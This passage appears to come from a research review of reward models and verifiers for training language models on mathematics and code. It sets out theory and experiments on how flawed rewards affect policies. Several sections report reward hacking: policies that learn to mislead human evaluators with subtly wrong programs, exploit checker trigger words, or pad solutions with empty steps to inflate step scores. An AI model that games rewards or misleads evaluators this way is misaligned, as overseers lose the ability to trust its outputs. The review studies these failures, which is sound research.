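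| Verifier size | Short reasoning style, up to 4,000 tokens | Long style, 4,000 | Long style, 8,000 | Long style, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.4 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| 7B | 50.1 | 51.3 | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 | 80.5 |

The short-style verifiers started from different models, so the first two columns differ in more than style, and the last three are easier to compare. Raising the token limit from 4,000 to 16,000 added 7 points for the smallest verifier and 18 for the largest. Long reasoning is therefore limited help to a model that reasons poorly, which may be why the smallest RM-R1 judges did little better than chance on code.

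One of the test sets contained wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of their tests. On these, the 14-billion-parameter verifier was right 44.2% of the time with short reasoning and 66.8% with the longest. Voting among several independent verdicts helped only modestly and could not replace longer reasoning. This result is some of the best evidence for the serial argument, because voting adds computation without lengthening any single chain of steps.

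*Aletheia* also tested ways to train verifiers with less compute. At every size, accuracy was about 13 points higher when verifiers learned from their wrong verdicts as well as their right ones. Small verifiers also needed to learn from verdicts they produced during training. Without these, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier lost 23 points and often failed to give a readable answer. Training the largest verifier by DPO on a fixed set of verdicts instead took about a fifth of the compute. This lowered its accuracy by less than 7 points, and not at all on the nearly correct programs.

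In a practical test, 21 verifiers each chose one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 contest problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and running the tests to find a correct program solved 26.2%. The best verifier solved 24.8% without running any code, which is 87% of the possible gain over random choice.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer

If judges fail because they don't work through the problem, their ability to solve it should matter. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested in both roles solved more coding problems than they judged correctly, with the reverse in mathematics:

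| Model | Coding, solved | Coding, judged | Maths, solved | Maths, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, because a judge can guess and must also be right in both orders. By a rough calculation, GPT-4o would be right in 87% of single comparisons if it always picked the right program for coding problems it could solve and guessed on the rest. Its actual accuracy was at most 80%, even assuming that it failed pairs only by changing its answer with the order. The other three models fall short by at least 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. In mathematics, all four scores are consistent with a judge that solves what it can and guesses on the rest. The samples are small,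 but the coding shortfall appears in every model.

The likely reason is that solving the problem first helps a judge more in mathematics than in code. A judge that has worked out that the answer is 77 can reject a response that ends in 75 without finding its mistake. Writing a correct program helps much less, because another correct program may look completely different and a faulty one may differ by a single character, so the judge still has to trace the candidates. RM-R1 judges also did better in mathematics than in code at every size.

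Judges may also repeat the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's score across all subjects fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on its own. The new pairs were harder for GPT-4o too, but its score fell by less than 3 points.

### How far a single pass can go

The best scalar reward models do well on problems like those in RM-Bench without written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 92.8% there, above the best RM-R1 judge (83.9%) and the slow mode of Wu, Zhang and colleagues (88.2%). Among the models built on Qwen3-8B, the scalar model roughly matched the slow mode on JudgeBench and came within 6 points of it on RM-Bench, but the scalar model needed over a thousand times as many training pairs.

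The results on harder code are less favourable to scalar models. The Llama version got 33 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs right, while DeepSeek-R1 got 39 and o3-mini at its high setting got all 42, under a stricter rule. Some of the reasoning behind the scalar model's success may have happened during labelling, when annotators had language models run code and check answers. A scalar model can learn from those verdicts without repeating the work.

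Faulty data may also have held back earlier scalar models. Chen and colleagues found a flaw in about 30% of the 80,000 preference pairs in a Skywork dataset. The affected pairs were mostly mathematics and code, and every rejected response among them contained a chat-formatting marker that no chosen response had. A reward model could rank these pairs perfectly by detecting the marker, without learning anything about correctness, so its later failures would not be evidence that a single pass is too short.

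Many judgements may need little reasoning. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several quick answers to each benchmark prompt and used long reasoning only when fewer than 80% of the answers agreed. By this test, about 58% of the prompts did not need long reasoning. Agreement is only a rough guide, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

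A judge that writes out its reasoning may still reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. The critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of RM-R1.

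Guessing could produce figures like these. A judge that reasons soundly about 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict, as in RM-R1, gives those guesses full credit. When the same researchers had models solve mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came from invalid reasoning, since a model is unlikely to guess the right number.

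The figures come from general preference pairs, where a reasonable critique can still differ from the human one. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques, and its judgments matched hand-made labels on 39 to 46 of 49 critiques, depending on how it measured similarity. The rate of flawed critiques could be quite different for mathematics and code, where a judge can compare final answers or find a specific bug.

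Judges can improve when training also rewards the critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave extra reward to correct verdicts whose critiques matched the main points of human critiques. Two models trained this way were more accurate on held-out pairs than versions rewarded only for the verdict. Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a model to predict the extra reward for pairs without them. The longer lists in *Aletheia* are a cheaper way to reduce correct verdicts reached by guessing, because a random choice among five programs is right only 20% of the time.

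## Theory: what optimisation does with a weak or inverted reward

Benchmarks test reward models on fixed pairs of answers, but in training a reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Its effect on the policy's accuracy depends on how its scores relate to correctness among the policy's own answers, and on how strongly training favours high scores. A benchmark accuracy below 50% is therefore not enough to tell whether the reward model will make the policy less accurate. Two simple mathematical models make this dependence precise, one for RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy and the other for an algorithm that developers often use for mathematics and code.

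### The best policy under a penalised reward

RLHF usually maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(response) / π₀(response)) over the responses that π writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

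Giving a response more probability gains its reward r but costs β log(π/π₀) plus a constant. At the optimum, moving probability from one response to another can't help, so r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every response to a prompt. Rearranging gives

π(response) = π₀(response) × exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s. Solving it for r gives the implicit reward of a DPO model.

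Now suppose that the reward is c for a correct answer plus s for an elaborate one, where c and s are the correctness signal and style effect estimated from RM-Bench's Easy and Hard accuracies. Let q_R be the share of the starting policy's right answers that are elaborate, and q_W the share of its wrong answers. Adding up the probabilities of the right and wrong answers gives

new odds of a right answer = old odds × exp(c/β) × [1 + q_R(exp(s/β) − 1)] / [1 + q_W(exp(s/β) − 1)].

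If right and wrong answers are equally likely to be elaborate, the fraction equals 1 and the odds rise by a factor of exp(c/β), however large s is. The policy gives more elaborate answers, but this doesn't make it less accurate. Random noise in the scores also cancels out if it has the same distribution for right and wrong answers.

For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, c is 0.10 and s is 0.60 in code, and c is 0.29 and s is 0.86 in mathematics. Suppose that the policy starts with 50% of its answers correct and that β is 0.25, on the same scale as c and s. Its accuracy at the optimum is then:

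| Right answers that are elaborate | Wrong answers that are elaborate | Accuracy, code | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 76% |
| 30% | 70% | 43% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 47% |

In the second row, the odds for code rise from 1 to exp(0.4), or 1.49, which is an accuracy of 60%. In the third row, elaborate style multiplies a response's weight by exp(2.4), or 11, and the share of elaborate answers rises from 50% to 90%. Most of these answers are wrong, so the fraction in the formula is 0.50, which lowers the odds to 0.75 and the accuracy to 43%. The average reward still rises from 0.35 to 0.59, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

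The same reward model can thus raise or lower the policy's accuracy, although its Hard accuracy is below 50% in both mathematics (28%) and code (31%). The policy does better in mathematics in every row, despite the slightly lower Hard accuracy, because the correctness signal is stronger there.

### How strongly style must go with error

With a very strong penalty, the policy barely moves, and the formula simplifies. The logarithm of the odds changes by approximately

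[c + s(q_R − q_W)] / β.

Accuracy therefore starts to fall if the share of elaborate answers is higher among wrong answers than among right ones by more than c/s. For the Skywork model, this threshold is about 17 percentage points in code, 34 in mathematics and 59 in chat. The figure for code is rough because it depends on a rough estimate of c.

Gaps larger than 17 points may well occur in code. In Frick and colleagues' PPE benchmark, the longer of two code answers was right only 31% of the time. If every answer were either long or short, with ties split evenly, wrong answers would be long 38 percentage points more often than right ones. The same calculation gives no gap for the benchmark's mathematics pairs. But length is only one part of style, and a faulty program may be long without being better presented. Liu and colleagues' code pairs show almost no such difference in length, so the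 gap probably depends on the policy and the tasks.

Other theoretical work also finds that the outcome depends on the correlation between the two rewards among the starting policy's outputs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies policies that learn to imitate their own successful attempts. When an imperfect reward defines success, the change in true reward has the same sign as the correlation between the true and imperfect advantages, which measure how much better each action is than the policy's average. In the code example, leaving out random noise, the correlation between reward and correctness is +0.16 when style is unrelated to correctness and −0.25 when 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones are elaborate.

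A positive correlation between the imperfect reward and the true reward gives only limited protection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound rises with the imperfect reward, in proportion to the correlation, but falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. A policy that moves far enough can lose true reward even if the correlation was positive at the start.

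### GRPO and Youden's J

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the two have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58.

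Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked what GRPO does when such rewards contain errors. In their model, a right answer earns 1 with probability TPR (the true-positive rate), and a wrong one earns 1 with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Youden's J is TPR − FPR, so on average a right answer earns J more than a wrong one. After GRPO's division, its average advantage is higher by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of wrong answers and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the model p changes over time as

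dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero, and grows towards 100% when J is negative. Learning is slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a policy that never writes a right answer can't learn at all. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors in the reward slow learning but don't change where it ends.

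The paper also shows that a KL penalty prevents a complete collapse when J is negative. The policy settles at a fixed share of wrong answers, which is higher than in the starting policy. With a weak penalty, that share can still be very close to 100%.

J has a simple relation to pairwise accuracy. When rewards are 0 or 1, the right answer's reward minus the wrong answer's is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If a tie counts as half a success, then

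pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + J/2.

An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a J of zero, and the Skywork model's accuracy of 28.4% on Hard mathematics comparisons corresponds to a J of −0.43. If every comparison in training were like the Hard ones, GRPO would make the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the results at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 training steps, with no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

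| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers not rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted directions. A J of −0.1, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 45%, wiped out almost all of the model's ability. With a J of +0.3, the model gained only 2 to 3 points in the same number of steps, so the collapse was faster than expected from the formula alone. One possible reason, according to Rad and colleagues, is that the policy's answers grew too long as it got worse and were cut off. The training software gave such answers zero reward even when they were on course to be right, which would have lowered J further.

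At the same J of 0.3, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. The formula's σ, the standard deviation of the reward, can explain this. When 87% of answers are wrong, as at the start, σ is 0.44 when the errors reward wrong answers and 0.19 when they fail to reward right ones, so the advantage of a right answer is more than twice as large in the second case.

The experiment supports the theory about direction better than the claim that errors affect only speed. No noisy run had caught up with the clean one after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether any would have with longer training.

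### Scores that are not binary

A scalar reward model's scores can take any value, and GRPO responds to the size of the differences between them. Suppose right answers lose 60% of comparisons by 0.5 points and win the other 40% by 2 points. Pairwise accuracy is 40%, but right answers score 0.5 points higher on average, so GRPO favours them. Conversely, if a reward model is usually right by a little and occasionally wrong by a lot, GRPO can favour wrong answers even though accuracy is above 50%. Accuracy below 50% is therefore a warning sign that training may favour wrong answers, but the average gap in scores is a better guide.

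### Errors that depend on the answer

The two-rate model also assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but with style bias they also depend on how the answer is written. The Skywork model's accuracies on code convert to J values of +0.52 for Easy comparisons, +0.14 for Normal and −0.39 for Hard. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are elaborate, the average J across the three kinds of comparison is +0.10. If 30% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones are elaborate, it is −0.08. The KL calculation gives the same signs, even though the two models make different assumptions about training.

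A policy can also learn to cause reward errors that depend on the content of its answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly. They deliberately added errors to the checker and trained two small language models with a variant of GRPO. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. A rule that rejected right answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

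Errors that rewarded wrong answers had more varied effects. A check that accepted answers close to correct was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Another check accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", the policy started writing code-like text with invented output, and accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate check.

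The "python" result is a clear counterexample to using J alone. The check always rewarded right answers, so TPR was 1 and J could never be negative. In the two-rate model, accuracy should have risen or, at worst, stalled. It probably fell because the policy learns general habits as well as individual answers. Code-like text was rewarded every time, while careful arithmetic was rewarded only when the answer was right. Training would then favour code-like text, which happened to produce wrong answers.

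A low error rate at the start gives little protection against this. Wrong answers containing "python" were initially rare, so the check looked very accurate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the size of the loss in these experiments depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

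Even random errors sometimes do more harm than the theory predicts. In one experiment covered by the survey, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned almost normally when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, which corresponds to a J of 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4.

Errors may also cluster within a GRPO group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this for mathematics answers checked by fixed rules. Among nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers, the correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, so a group provided about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent answers. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of each question. Clustering doesn't change the average gap between right and wrong answers, but it makes the training signal from each group less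 reliable.

### Why accuracy does not set the speed of learning

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still provide a poor training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of learning depends on reward variance, or how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. If those responses all get nearly the same score, training only weakly favours the better ones, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

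"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward across the policy's responses, raised to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The paper also constructs an extreme case where training is arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model succeeds because it gives one very good response a much higher score than all the others.

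In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was trained with several reward models, and another reward model served as the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately compressed scores led to slower improvement than models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training with one of these inaccurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The comparison covered only a handful of rewards, including the one with artificially compressed scores, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

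High reward variance is useful only if it comes from correctness. In the code example with style unrelated to correctness, correctness contributes c²/4 to the variance and style contributes s²/4, which is 36 times as much. A policy trained on this reward would become elaborate long before it became correct. Razin and colleagues saw something similar with RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model. It had the highest variance of the four they compared and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because the model's accuracy was low.

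*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking mistakes differ in how much harm they do. A mistake about two responses that both score below the policy's average usually has little effect, because training makes both less probable anyway. Some mistakes help. If a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one, an accurate reward can make the policy settle on the mediocre one for a long time, and scoring the mediocre response too low avoids this. The same reasoning applies to partial credit, such as a reward for passing some of the unit tests. When Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two writing constraints at once, partial credit could lead it to learn only one of them if that one was much easier at the start.

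They also adjusted pairwise accuracy to ignore mistakes that were probably harmless. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4.

### Overoptimisation

Even a reward model that helps at first can do harm if training continues for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the gold model first rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

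If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − bd) for best-of-N, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks when d is a/(2b) and is back at its starting level when d is twice as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and optimising against them produced little gain.

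Independent random noise can't explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. The expected gain in true reward is the gain in score multiplied by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

This factor is always positive, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

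The conclusion changes if wrong answers have noisier scores than right ones. Take the code example again, with style unrelated to correctness, and suppose that the random scatter in the scores is normally distributed and 10% larger for wrong answers. Pairwise accuracy within one style hardly changes, from 54.0% to 53.8%. But the highest scores now belong disproportionately to wrong answers, and the logarithm of the odds of a right answer changes by

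0.1/β − 0.0525/β².

As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises from 50% to just over 51%, then falls below 50% once β is less than about 0.53. At β = 0.25 it is 39%, compared with 60% when the scatter is equal. A benchmark could hardly detect this difference between the two reward models, because ordinary pairs contain few of the extreme scores that strong optimisation selects.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to responses that were unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to prefer length without limit. Optimisation would then produce answers much longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length improves them.

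More preference data allows a policy to move further before this happens. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a formula for how much further. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Letting K grow well beyond log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. More data helps little, since going from 100,000 comparisons to 10 million raises the limit by about 18%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but the labels came from the same reward model that defined the true reward. The formula therefore doesn't cover preference labels that favour style over correctness, and more labels of that kind would not remove the bias.

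A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The code example can produce the last pattern. When 30% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones are elaborate, weakening the penalty first lowers accuracy, to about 43% at a β of 0.28. Accuracy then recovers as β falls further, passing 50% at 0.12 and reaching 76% at 0.05.

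### Why a reward model's accuracy changes during training

The recovery in the code example happens because the policy changes the kinds of answers that the reward model compares. At a β of 0.25, 83% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones are elaborate. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 14, which is below the threshold of 17. Most pairs now have the same style (Normal comparisons, in RM-Bench's terms), so the correctness signal has more influence on which answer scores higher.

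Real policies may not recover like this, because stylistic features such as length can keep increasing. Even once every answer has headings and lists, the reward model can keep favouring longer ones.

A policy's answers can also differ from the reward model's training and test pairs from the start. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained only on existing pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, ranked 76% of such pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's own responses, ranked 63% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. Training a policy against reward models that did well on existing pairs but poorly on the policy's responses tended to produce a high reward without a matching improvement in quality.

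Improving the policy can make a verifier less accurate, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without an answer key and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If it accepted 80% of right answers in both cases, J would drop from 0.48 to −0.03.

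## Experiments that optimised a model against such rewards

In theory, a flawed reward model can make a policy more or less accurate, depending on the policy's answers. Experiments with real models have found both outcomes. Most differ from the case that RM-Bench's results raise concerns about, in which a developer trains a policy on mathematics or code using only a reward model fitted to preferences. Some used the reward model to select answers without training a policy, some combined it with a correctness check, and some replaced it with a simpler reward.

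### Selecting the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model can only choose well or badly among the answers it is given. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, tested it with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that ranked only 28% of RM-Bench's Hard mathematics pairs correctly. They compared it with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, and with a reward model that scores each step of a solution. These are the percentages of problems solved:

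| Policy and problems | One answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N, Skywork | Best-of-N, step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 78 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 46 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OlympiadBench | 24 | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85 | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 38 | 57 | 47 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OlympiadBench | 11 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

Selecting answers with the Skywork model beat taking a single answer in every row, by 5 to 19 points, despite the model's failure on Hard pairs. This is probably because the candidates all came from one policy and looked similar, so most comparisons resembled RM-Bench's Normal pairs, on which the model was right 66% of the time.

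A single answer is a weak baseline, however. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, did about as well as the Skywork model in five of the six rows and 10 points better in the other. Weighting each vote by its reward raised the Skywork model's score for Llama on MATH from 47% to 53%, but counting votes equally gave 57%.

Li and colleagues also grouped the MATH problems by how often the policy solved them. Majority voting did better on easy problems and the reward models did better on hard ones. This is partly because the most common answer to an easy problem is nearly always correct, so a reward model that overrules it will nearly always be wrong. On hard problems voting fails, so a reward model can hardly do worse.

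As the number of samples grew, the reward models more often dropped a right answer in favour of a wrong one. The highest-scoring wrong answer had typically appeared fewer than five times among the samples for that problem. Li and colleagues suspect that rare answers are unlike anything in the reward models' training pairs. But if a policy makes many different mistakes, most of its wrong answers will be rare, so random scoring errors could produce the same pattern. Their results on sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, support their explanation somewhat better. Best-of-N accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, while majority voting held up until the temperature passed 0.9.

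In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sample up to 10,000 answers for each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer was right, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote, by the highest score from the reward model ArmoRM, and by a vote weighted with ArmoRM's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from solving 40.5% of problems to 41.4%, or about one extra problem.

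Even a fairly good reward model has difficulty finding a rare right answer. Suppose that a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and that the reward model ranks 71% of right–wrong pairs correctly, as ArmoRM did on the MATH pairs in PPE. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with equal spread for right and wrong answers, the top-scoring answer will be right about 6% of the time with 100 samples and 14% with 10,000. Accuracy should therefore keep rising slowly with more samples, though by much less than coverage. Brown and colleagues instead saw it almost stop rising, which suggests that wrong answers got the very highest scores more often than this calculation assumes, but one reward model and 128 problems are too few to be sure.

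The model mostly got the right answers by reasoning rather than by lucky guesses, so a reward model could in principle have recognised them. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the right answer and found valid reasoning in 96, including 11 of the 15 from problems the model rarely solved.

For code, a project's test suite provides a much better selector for comparison. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250, because the tests could identify a working attempt. The same tests decided whether an issue counted as resolved, so no selector could have exceeded 56% with those attempts.

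Using a preference-trained reward model to choose among more candidate programs can lower the correctness of the one chosen. Frick and colleagues had reward models choose among 1 to 32 answers to each question in PPE. On the MBPP-Plus programming tasks, many of the models chose less accurate programs once the number of candidates passed a certain point. The longer program was usually the wrong one in this test, so a bias toward longer answers may have contributed.

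### Training on a reward that approves wrong programs

Training can expose more of a reward's weaknesses, because the policy can learn to write answers it would almost never have produced before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, which they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.

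For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, rather than using a learned reward model. They chose this rule because human evaluators in a pilot study typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements of the same programs, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed every test.

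Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on questions about long passages of text, with a policy built on Llama-2-7B. One version used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another used one trained on human judgements of answers to this kind of question.

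| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, % | Wrong answers approved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Passage questions, task-specific model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, which is almost exactly what would happen if every additional approval went to a faulty program. The evaluators were no less careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

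After training, the faulty programs were harder to catch. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but all of the evaluator's tests, while the original policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

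Every correct program passes the two easiest tests, so this reward never rejected a correct program. Its Youden's J was positive as long as it rejected some wrong ones, and the simple two-rate model would predict improvement. Wen and colleagues also trained the policy on the full set of tests, which did raise its accuracy, so the problem was the reward, not their training method. Learning to pass simple tests was evidently easier for the policy than learning to solve the problems.

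The programming result is indirect evidence about preference-trained reward models, because the reward was designed to imitate evaluators' checks and was not learned from their preferences. The Chatbot Arena version did use a preference-trained model, but on reading comprehension. The programming sample was also small, with the error rate rising for nine of the ten evaluators (p = 0.049). Still, the study shows that human approval can rise substantially while correctness does not improve, so a developer who relied on human ratings would wrongly conclude that the model had become more accurate.

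### Adding a reward model to a correctness check

A developer with an answer key might still hope that a learned reward would supply extra guidance. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this idea. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, always rewarding correct final answers, and added scores from two kinds of reward model. One estimated whether the whole solution was correct, and the other scored each step. Both learned from correctness labels, not preferences. Accuracy on the MATH test problems was as follows:

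| Reward | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6 |
| Plus whole-solution score | 30.6 |
| Plus step scores | 11.2 |
| Plus step scores, normalised, second epoch | 29.7 |
| Plus step scores, normalised, fifth epoch | 12.4 |
| Plus step scores, with both corrections described below | 31.4 |

The whole-solution score made no difference, presumably because it only estimated what the answer key already supplied. The step scores more than halved the policy's accuracy from its level before training. The 11.2% figure is from the first of five epochs, and accuracy fell further after that.

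The trained policy had learned to write many short steps, whose scores added up to a large total. In one solution, steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" scored above 0.9 each, and the text then degenerated into single words and an emoji. In the paper's main experiments, a correct final answer earned 5 and each step could earn up to 1, so six empty steps at 0.9 each would earn more than a correct final answer.

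Gao, Xu and colleagues fixed this by changing how the scores add up. Their first correction, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets anything above zero to zero. A good step then earns nothing and a bad one incurs a penalty, so padding no longer pays. Their second, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of a solution with K steps, and the last step gets no step reward, the total is

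(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁.

Everything except the first score cancels, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the policy writes. With both corrections, accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with the answer key alone. The paper reports improvements over using only the answer key for nearly all of the other Qwen models it tested, up to 7 billion parameters.

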